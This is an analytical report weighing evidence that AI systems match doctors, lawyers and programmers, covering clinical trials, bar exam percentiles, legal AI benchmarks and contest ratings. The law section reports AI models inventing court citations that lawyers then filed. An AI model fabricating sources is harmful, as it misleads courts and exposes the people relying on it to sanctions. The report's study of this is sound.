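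Headlines overstate the evidence that models match experts in radiology. MedGemma's lead over radiology residents on ReXVQA is weak evidence, since a model that never saw the X-rays also beat the residents' average. ReXrank, another benchmark in the comment, has models write full reports on 10,000 chest X-ray studies from 67 American sites and scores each report by how closely it matches a reference report. This is a sensible way to rank models, but it can't show that one has overtaken radiologists, because a model would lose marks for correctly reporting a tumour missing from the reference report.

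## Medicine: effects on patients and on adoption

A model that diagnoses written cases better than doctors helps patients only if someone acts on its answers and this improves the patients' health. Few studies have measured whether this happens. In one of the first randomised trials to do so, researchers gave an AI assistant to some health workers in Kenya and compared their patients with those of colleagues without it.

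### The Kenyan trial

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 officers to use an assistant called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

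AI Consult runs inside the clinics' record system. When an officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the notes so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. The officer can ignore the advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had the AI.

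Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, the odds ratio that would mean no effect.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions probably because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. These invented figures show how such a mix can reverse a result:

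| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 14 of 400 (3.5%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 23 of 1,000 (2.3%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where failures are common. The adjusted figure is therefore fairer.

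Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The interval makes an effect that large unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. If the AI prevented a quarter of failures, a trial would need roughly 35,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, on similar assumptions. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients. The paper's abstract states that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

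Patient outcomes also had little room to improve. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Even a much better diagnosis may not change their outcomes.

The officers' records did improve. Physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may be better writing and not better care. The few measures of what officers did changed less. For example, they prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients when they had AI and 79% when they didn't, although these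 groups were small.

### The earlier study at the same clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study of almost the same tool, sounds far more positive. It compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult, and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI. Several of its authors work for Penda or OpenAI.

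The two studies agree more than these headline results suggest. Both found that the AI improved visit records, and neither detected a benefit to patients. In the 2025 study, physicians identified errors by reading those records. When Penda's staff phoned patients in that study, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not significant.

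Korom and colleagues also had models grade the visits. Grades from GPT-4.1 showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians' grades showed 13%. The benefit would have looked much larger if the study had relied on a model grader.

Neither study tested AI alone, so neither shows whether it would have treated these patients better or worse than the officers did. Both used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. A newer model might help more, but the highest-scoring model isn't always the best choice for a busy clinic. Penda found that officers needed advice before they moved on to the next decision, so it valued speed over the better answers that slower reasoning models could give.

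### Members of the public

Patients can also consult a model directly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a team led by Andrew Bean at Oxford gave 1,298 people medical scenarios, such as a young man getting a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

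| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either measure. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three problems. People often didn't know what information to give the model, small changes in wording could produce very different answers, and people struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both.

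The models are old, and participants may have tried less hard than someone in real pain because they were imagining an illness. But a lack of medical knowledge in the models doesn't explain the result on naming conditions, because the models alone were right 95% of the time. A model that knew more medicine would still have missed details that users never mentioned, unless it asked for them.

Bean's team also found that neither standard medical tests nor simulated patients predicted these failures. This is a reason for caution about MIRA, the hospital agent, because it questioned simulated patients. It is less of a problem for Google's AMIE, which interviewed human actors and was built to lead the conversation, though an actor who has studied a case may give clearer answers than a worried patient.

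### The argument for AI without doctors

If people get less from a model than it can do by itself, perhaps the model should work alone. Ezekiel Emanuel, a health policy scholar and former White House adviser, made that case in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. The argument of Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, goes roughly like this:

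1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors working with AI. A doctor who oversees such a system is therefore likely to make its results worse.
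3. AI is improving quickly, while doctors who rely on it may lose skills.
4. So AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, at these five tasks.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030.

Much of the evidence on the five tasks comes from studies like those in the previous section. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several, including the AMIE consultations with actors and Microsoft's comparison with doctors who had no reference works. Another reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. In one listed study that did involve real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose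 in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This is a large practical benefit, but adjusting one drug is a small part of managing diabetes.

The argument also has a gap between its first two steps. "Rivals or outperforms" includes tasks on which AI and doctors are about equal, but the claim about oversight applies only where AI is consistently better. The argument therefore doesn't support removing the doctor from tasks on which they are about equal.

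### Does oversight make AI worse?

Arithmetic shows how the claim about oversight could be true. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and a doctor reviews them all. The doctor corrects 30% of the AI's mistakes but also wrongly overrules 2% of its good decisions. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor fixes 30 mistakes and adds 18, so the review helps. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the doctor fixes 3 and adds about 20, so the review makes the results worse.

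This calculation assumes that doctors overrule good advice just as often when the AI improves, and that all mistakes are equally serious. If the three mistakes the doctor catches would have killed patients and the 20 new ones are trivial, the review is still worth having.

The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone. But where the AI was better than the people, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. Where the people were better, the combination scored 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone.

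Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it. In one experiment, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In the same experiment, people scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most tested older kinds of AI. An update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a similar pattern across 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and humans made small checks.

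Both reviews therefore support the claim on average, but mostly for cases where the AI gives advice and a person decides. In the newer review, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. For example, the AI could suggest diagnoses while a doctor examines the patient and discusses the options.

Three trials tested the claim directly on doctors who used GPT-4. Two are the Goh trials from the previous section, reported here with the scores of the doctors who had AI help. The doctors without AI could use ordinary reference works.

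| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 (diagnosis) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025 (management) | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Everett, 2025 (diagnosis) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |

The first trial fits the *JAMA* argument well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to half of 50 doctors, and it made little difference to their scores (2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8). The model did far better alone, but the researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts, while the doctors wrote their own. More than a quarter of all participants had used such a model at most once. The trial can't show whether the doctors rejected good advice or failed to get it.

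Goh's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), fits the argument less well. The 92 doctors had to decide what to do next for patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 0.9 points lower than the model alone, but the confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 7 points higher. The trial therefore found no clear evidence that adding a doctor lowered the model's score, though it was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

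Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested diagnosis again with the same kind of cases and scoring as the first trial. They wrote the prompt themselves and had the AI compare its assessment with the doctor's and point out disagreements. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they saw it second. The AI alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section, and neither group of doctors scored significantly lower. Better design seems to have removed most of the loss found in the first trial, although the two trials had different doctors and graders.

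Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of the three trials, so the claim that doctors and AI are better together still needs evidence. The trials used short written cases, which leave out the parts of the job where a doctor might add most. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their 2024 result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

The Kenyan trial provides some evidence for the claim from real consultations. Physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had shown a red alert. They judged 92% of its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20% of it and ignored 23%. The physicians considered only 28% of the officers' choices about whether to follow the advice justified. Officers probably wasted much useful advice, but the trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show that patients would have done better if the AI had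 decided.

### The replies

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for US doctors, argues that doctors must stay involved. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, AMA chief executive John Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in an emergency room. That is a reasonable point about what patients want now, but it isn't evidence about which care is better.

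Whyte's better reply, in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, is that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but "medicine is not a collection of tasks." A system could be better at all five tasks and still give worse care if nobody notices that a patient is too frightened to mention a symptom. Emanuel and colleagues limit their claim to cognitive tasks, so this objection applies mainly to the inference that doing those tasks well means giving the best care.

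The physician Sumant Ranji makes a similar objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, based on the history of efforts to improve hospitals. He says the main lesson of that history is that improving easily measured things, such as how well doctors follow guidelines, often doesn't improve patients' health. Most studies in which AI beats doctors measure this sort of thing. His example is the Kenyan trial, where the notes improved but the treatment failure rate did not.

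Ranji is right that the studies haven't shown better outcomes, but the Kenyan trial is a weaker example than it seems. It was too small to detect a modest benefit, and it tested health workers using AI, whereas the *JAMA* article argues for AI alone. Nobody has shown that a doctor with a chatbot, the arrangement the AMA prefers, improves patients' health either.

Emanuel accepts much of this. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), he said that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations, and blamed this on the lack of rules for approval, liability and payment. The cardiologist Eric Topol commented that the claim of superiority "remains unproven", though he isn't sceptical of medical AI in general. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) credits AI with more accurate reading of medical images, citing randomised trials.

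Three of the four *JAMA* authors have financial ties to the industry. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare companies. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors chose, though they don't make the argument wrong. The article is an opinion piece, although The Medical Republic reports that the journal's press release called it a "peer-reviewed study". The AMA has an interest too, because it represents people whose jobs are at stake.

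### Adoption

According to Southwick, 81% of American doctors told the AMA in March 2026 that they use AI at work, double the share in 2023. The rise coincided with many headlines about AI beating doctors, but the timing is weak evidence that the headlines caused it. The uses in the survey include writing up conversations, finding research and preparing patients to leave hospital, and the studies comparing AI with doctors hardly tested any of these.

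Doctors who explain their choice of tool tend to give practical reasons. The company that makes OpenEvidence, a model that answers medical questions from published research, reports that an estimated 40% of American doctors use it. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a paediatrician says that OpenEvidence has a layout that suits clinicians and gives references. Adam Rodman, who worked on Brodeur's emergency-room study, uses it to look up drug doses but prefers a general model for a second opinion on a hard case.

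Companies do care about benchmark scores. When researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, reported in June 2026 that general models beat OpenEvidence, the company demanded a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest and that the general models had been trained on the test answers. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped run that study and paid the doctors who judged the responses. Both studies compared AI products with each other, so they may affect which product a hospital buys, but they don't show whether it should trust AI over a doctor.

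Penda is a useful case because its staff wrote down their reasons. Korom and colleagues open their paper by noting that leading models now often outperform doctors on benchmarks, and present their study as a way to find out whether patients benefit. These comparisons helped to motivate the study, but they can't fully explain why Penda adopted the tool, because its first AI version dates from February 2024 and most of the comparisons the paper cites came out in 2025. Penda's staff say their confidence to expand came from their own audit of 100 cases, which found no unsafe advice. The clinics had also used simpler decision software since 2019.

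Comparisons with doctors have had a clearer influence on research. Everett and colleagues say they ran their trial because of Goh's surprising result, and Agweyu and colleagues cite both of Goh's trials among their reasons for testing AI in real clinics. Neal Khosla has said that Curai's founding mission, which came before the evidence, was to prove that AI could outperform people at the core cognitive work of medicine.

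Regulators who approved a system because it beat doctors on a test are harder to find. Axios says autonomous care may spread ahead of regulation in Utah, which has a pilot scheme for AI prescription renewals, but doesn't link this to any comparison with doctors. In the same week as the *JAMA* article, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper that considers assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. The timing doesn't show that either influenced the other.

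If the FDA adopted that approach, comparisons with doctors could become part of how AI systems reach patients. A score above the doctors' average would be only a first step, because doctors must spend years treating patients under supervision as well as pass exams. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be a long trial in working clinics.

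## Law: from the bar exam to legal work

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score in about the top 10% of test-takers. The score has held up much better than the percentile, which also depends on who else took the exam.

### How GPT-4 took the exam

Many US states share the Uniform Bar Exam, which lasts 12 hours over two days. It has 400 points, and states set pass marks between 260 and 273. Katz and Bommarito, two legal scholars, tested GPT-4 on past questions with two employees of the legal technology company Casetext. These are the results that Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, published:

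| Part | What candidates do | Points available | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions | 200 | 157 |
| Essays | 6 essays | 120 | 84 |
| Performance tests | 2 tasks, such as writing a memo from a supplied file | 80 | 56 |
| Total | | 400 | 297 |

GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, while students average about 68%. Three months earlier, the best GPT-3.5 score in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) was 50.3%. OpenAI checked its training data for the test questions and reported no contamination.

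The written score is less certain. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed guide for each question, and practise on a shared set of essays until they mark consistently. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded GPT-4's essays and agreed on each mark. They compared its answers with "good" answers from real candidates, which state examiners publish without their marks. Outside colleagues who marked samples gave marks at least as high. GPT-4 also answered each essay one sub-question at a time, with the wording slightly edited, because this produced more detailed answers.

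It averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts. The points in the table are 70% of those available, because 4.2/6 = 0.7. Real examiners adjust written marks so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice scores, so the value of a 4.2 depends on how the other candidates did.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it got its figure. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers used results from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, so they are an unusually weak comparison group.

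Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, compared the same score with other groups. His estimated percentiles are:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez did not have first-time candidates' individual scores, so he assumed that they followed a bell curve and estimated its average and spread from published figures. On that curve, about 62 of every 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and about 30 score below 270, the pass mark he used. GPT-4 therefore outscores about 32 of the 70 who pass, or 46%. This is closer to the 45th percentile given in his results section than to the 48th given in his abstract, so the lower figure is probably right.

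GPT-4's estimated percentile for written work, the 15th, is probably too low. Martínez made the estimate after removing everyone whose written score was below 135, half the pass mark. But the exam generally has no minimum for each part, so some people pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers. Including them would raise GPT-4's percentile.

Martínez's evidence supports the claim that GPT-4 passed. He repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. GPT-4 scored 27 points above the pass mark of 270, so it would have failed only if its written average had been below about 3.4 instead of 4.2. Its percentile on the written section is much more sensitive to the marking. Scoring nine points lower on that section would move GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates.

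The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress. Their paper was mainly about whether GPT-4 could pass and mentioned the percentile only in passing. But the weaker comparison group accounts for most of the difference between the 90th percentile and the 62nd, whether or not the essay marks are right.

Sloan, reporting for Reuters in 2023, wrote that AI could outperform most law graduates on the bar exam. That still holds on Martínez's figures for first-time candidates. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, went much further and said the result proved that AI could do complex legal tasks as well as humans or better. A bar exam can't prove that, because it tests general principles instead of any one state's law, and candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. Even a true 90th percentile score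 would be weak evidence of how good a lawyer someone is.

Strong multiple-choice results don't guarantee good legal writing either. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts gave answers from o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus an average of 25.6 out of 100. These models are old, so current ones may do much better.

### The Vals reports

Vals AI, the testing company that runs the GPQA Diamond leaderboard, has compared lawyers with commercial AI products on tasks from law firms. Its first report covered seven tasks. Cognia, a legal services company, supplied the lawyers, and software graded all the answers against reference answers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) gives the main results.

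At least one AI tool beat the lawyers on each of four tasks: extracting data, answering questions about documents, summarising documents and analysing transcripts. On document questions, the tool Harvey scored 94.8% and the lawyers 70.1%. Harvey tied with the lawyers at 80.2% on writing chronologies. The lawyers won at redlining (editing contracts) and at research in EDGAR, a database of US company filings.

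Vendors chose which tasks to enter, so the report doesn't compare lawyers with AI in general. Only one tool, Oliver, attempted the EDGAR research, and it scored 55.2% against the lawyers' 70.1%. On other tasks, the report compares the best of several tools with a single score for the lawyers, which favours the AI.

The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, came out in October 2025 and had a stronger design. Law firms wrote 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers with research experience, supplied by a US firm, had two weeks to answer them and could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

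The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Three were made for legal work (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). The fourth, ordinary ChatGPT, matched them on accuracy but did worse on sources.

The lawyers still did better on four of the ten question types and received fewer scores of zero. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks because they wrote short, direct answers that left out some points in the reference answers. A client might prefer a shorter answer, so part of the AI's lead may come from the rubric.

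Some of the published figures also don't match. Vals AI reports that the AI products did better on 75% of the questions, by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers led by 9 points where they did better. If the lawyers led on the other 25%, the AI's overall lead would be about 21 points, but it is only 5 to 9 points in the overall scores. Vals AI may define the margins differently, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

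Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so those with poor results could leave. LexisNexis withdrew from the first report and told Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the results out of date. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that vLex withdrew from the second, and that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part. The second report is good evidence that some AI products, including a general one, beat these lawyers at answering research questions, but it has no results for products from the three biggest legal research companies.

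### Newer comparisons

A 2026 study compared AI with law professors. According to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, professors wrote 40 questions like those first-year students ask about contracts, and both they and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered them. The professors compared answers without knowing who had written them and preferred the AI's 75% of the time. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* reports that the professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers.

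The lower rate of harmful answers suggests that the AI didn't win on style alone. But the study's nearly 3,000 comparisons involve only 16 professors and 40 questions, so they provide much less evidence than that many independent comparisons would. The study also tested tutoring, and briefly explaining contract law to a student is quite different from advising a client in a contract dispute.

Thomson Reuters (2026) tested its own product, CoCounsel, on 50 tasks that it estimated would take a lawyer six hours each. It reports that CoCounsel finished each task in under eight minutes and that attorneys preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. On the rest, attorneys judged the expert's answer at least as good. Even so, a lawyer might be glad to get a slightly worse draft in eight minutes and spend an hour improving it.

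Two other benchmarks from 2026 give full credit only if an answer meets every requirement. The legal AI company Harvey made one with more than 1,200 tasks, and leading models completed fewer than 10% of them, according to *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026).

The other comes from Vals AI. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys wrote 413 research questions, each with about nine requirements on average. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available partial credit but answered only 42.9% of the questions fully correctly. Such a gap is normal when a fully correct answer must meet every requirement. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of nine requirements would meet all nine only 39% of the time.

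On 29.5% of questions, models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, such as the main legal conclusion. They did worst on family law, and did less well when authorities conflicted. Without its research tools, Opus 4.8 fell to 8.7%.

Drozdov and colleagues didn't test lawyers, so 42.9% may be above or below what a lawyer would score. The lawyers in the 2025 report often gave short answers that earned partial credit, and many of those would count as wrong on this test. The score is more useful for deciding how much to check a model's work, and it is too low for a lawyer to skip the check safely. The models tested came out between February and June 2026, and newer ones may do better.

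### Trials with law students

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota has worked on three randomised trials of how much AI helps with legal tasks. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), gave some law students GPT-4 and graded everyone's work blind. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster on every kind of task, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most.

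The second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and vLex's Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. The tasks included a client email, a contract and a legal memo.

LawSites (2025) reports that Vincent AI and o1-preview both substantially improved quality on four of the six tasks and efficiency on nearly all of them. A post on TGStat puts the gains on five tasks at 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The post calls these gains in performance, but quality rose on only four tasks, so the figures probably reflect speed as well.

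The third trial, from April 2026, used about 100 second- and third-year students to test the common worry that students who rely on AI will learn less law. The researchers report in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it early on did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles.

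Together, the trials suggest that newer tools improve the quality of legal work as well as its speed. But all the participants were students. If AI helps weaker workers most, as the first trial suggests, experienced lawyers may gain less. And the trials measured people using AI, so they can't show whether AI alone matches a lawyer.

### Invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier cases, and AI models sometimes cite cases that don't exist. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

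An average score can hide this problem. In the second Vals report, an answer that was correct and well presented but cited only invented cases could still score 60%. A lawyer who filed that answer could face sanctions, and the judge would have good reason to distrust the rest of the brief.

Longer documents are also more likely to contain an error. Magesh and colleagues, whom Drozdov and colleagues cite, found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated, or made up false information, on 17% to 33% of queries. If a brief depends on ten queries, each with an independent 17% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 84%. At 2% per query, it would still be 18%. According to Stanford HAI, an earlier study found that general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries.

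Those rates are for older tools. In Legal Research Bench, 4.3% of all attempts, or about one in seven of the otherwise complete answers, failed only because a cited link was invalid or didn't lead to the stated source. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because a broken link is much less serious than an invented case.

People make citation errors too. vLex says in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that, in Schwarcz's second trial, students using Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations than students working without AI. vLex makes the tool, but its claim shows why error rates, like accuracy, need a human baseline.

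Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter, still incomplete, had 117.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem overall. Better models are a plausible explanation, especially if more people are using AI. But the database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so it probably misses many real cases that a model described wrongly, which are harder to spot than invented ones.

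Most of the AI hallucination cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). But professionals also get caught. A Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) describes a senior British prosecutor who cited an invented case, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected or confirmed cases in Britain by October.

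### How parity claims affected adoption

Vendors are the clearest users of parity claims. According to LawSites (2023), Casetext had just launched CoCounsel, which runs on GPT-4, when its employees helped give GPT-4 the bar exam. One of them, Casetext co-founder Pablo Arredondo, said the model heralded "a new age in the practice of law". The exam result was therefore also an advertisement for CoCounsel. Katz was more modest about the result, telling Wilkins in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters* that he didn't really care about the bar exam itself and valued the result because it made the change in AI easy for people to grasp.

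Vendors soon used the Vals reports in their marketing too. Alexi advertises 80% accuracy against 71% for lawyers, but those figures leave out the part of the score that depends on sources. Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than 10 points on each of the four tasks it entered. That can't be right, because no tool beat the lawyers at writing chronologies, which was one of the four. Artificial Lawyer's account suggests the 10-point lead was an average over the four tasks.

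Commentators simplified the results further. According to Elevate's *Debunking the Myth* (2025), legal pundits almost universally took the first Vals report to mean that AI was "better than lawyers". Elevate sells legal services, so it has a stake in the argument, but it is right that the report doesn't support such a broad claim. The lawyers won two of the seven tasks and tied on a third.

Thomson Reuters, which now owns CoCounsel, has since criticized the kind of test that helped make the product well known. In *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, Alexander (2026) writes for the company that bar exam questions were never designed to reflect how legal work happens.

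It is harder to show that parity claims led law firms to buy anything. Firms supplied questions for the Vals reports, and Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI told Artificial Lawyer that the firms were tired of running their own trials of many tools. So firms wanted independent test results, but this doesn't show that a win over lawyers decided any purchase. *From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025) cites a September 2025 statement by Thomson Reuters that more than 20,000 organisations relied on CoCounsel, but many of them may have chosen it because they already used the company's other products.

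The evidence about investors is also circumstantial. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext a few months after the bar exam result, but Casetext already had a working product and early access to GPT-4, so the timing doesn't show that the exam influenced the deal. Courts have responded mainly to AI's mistakes rather than its test scores, by sanctioning people who cite invented cases in their filings.

The use of AI in legal work has still grown quickly. Hicks cites a 2026 industry report in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work. In a Law360 Pulse survey that summer, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. These surveys don't measure why people use AI, and a student may use it simply to save time.

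Hicks notes that people who represent themselves often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. For them, the more relevant comparison may be between using AI and having no help at all, which a benchmark that compares AI with lawyers doesn't measure.

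## Coding: from contests to working software

A computer can check a program by running it, so comparing AI with programmers takes less human judgement than comparing it with doctors or lawyers. Thousands of people also enter programming contests, and researchers can use their scores as a human baseline. But professional programmers mostly change large programs that other people wrote, and a colleague may reject a change that passes every automated test.

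### How a model gets a contest rating

For *ALE-Bench*, Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) collected 40 past contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese company. Each contest sets one optimisation problem, such as planning delivery routes, for which nobody knows the best possible answer. About 1,000 people typically enter, and they have four hours or one to two weeks to keep improving their programs.

To rate a model, the researchers run its program on a contest's test cases and see where its score would have ranked among the human entries. They convert the rank into a number called a performance, usually between 0 and 3,500, which can be compared across contests. They then use AtCoder's formula to combine the model's performances into a rating.

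That formula gives good results far more weight than bad ones. In simplified form, it sorts the results from best to worst and gives each about 83% of the weight of the one before, so the best ten of 40 results carry about 85% of the total weight. Suppose a steady model gets 1,200 in all 40 contests, and an erratic one gets 2,000 in five and 900 in the other 35. The erratic model's average is about 1,040, below the steady model's 1,200, but its rating is about 1,570, compared with 1,200 for the steady model.

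This makes sense for people. It encourages them to take risks, and they have less reason to withhold an entry when they expect a poor rank. But a model on ALE-Bench attempts the same fixed set of problems whatever happens, so the rating mostly hides its failures. Imajuku and colleagues recommend the plain average instead, and their results show how much the choice matters:

| | Average performance | Rating | Contests with a performance of 1,600 or more |
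|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 1,044 | 1,456 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 872 | 1,422 | 5% |
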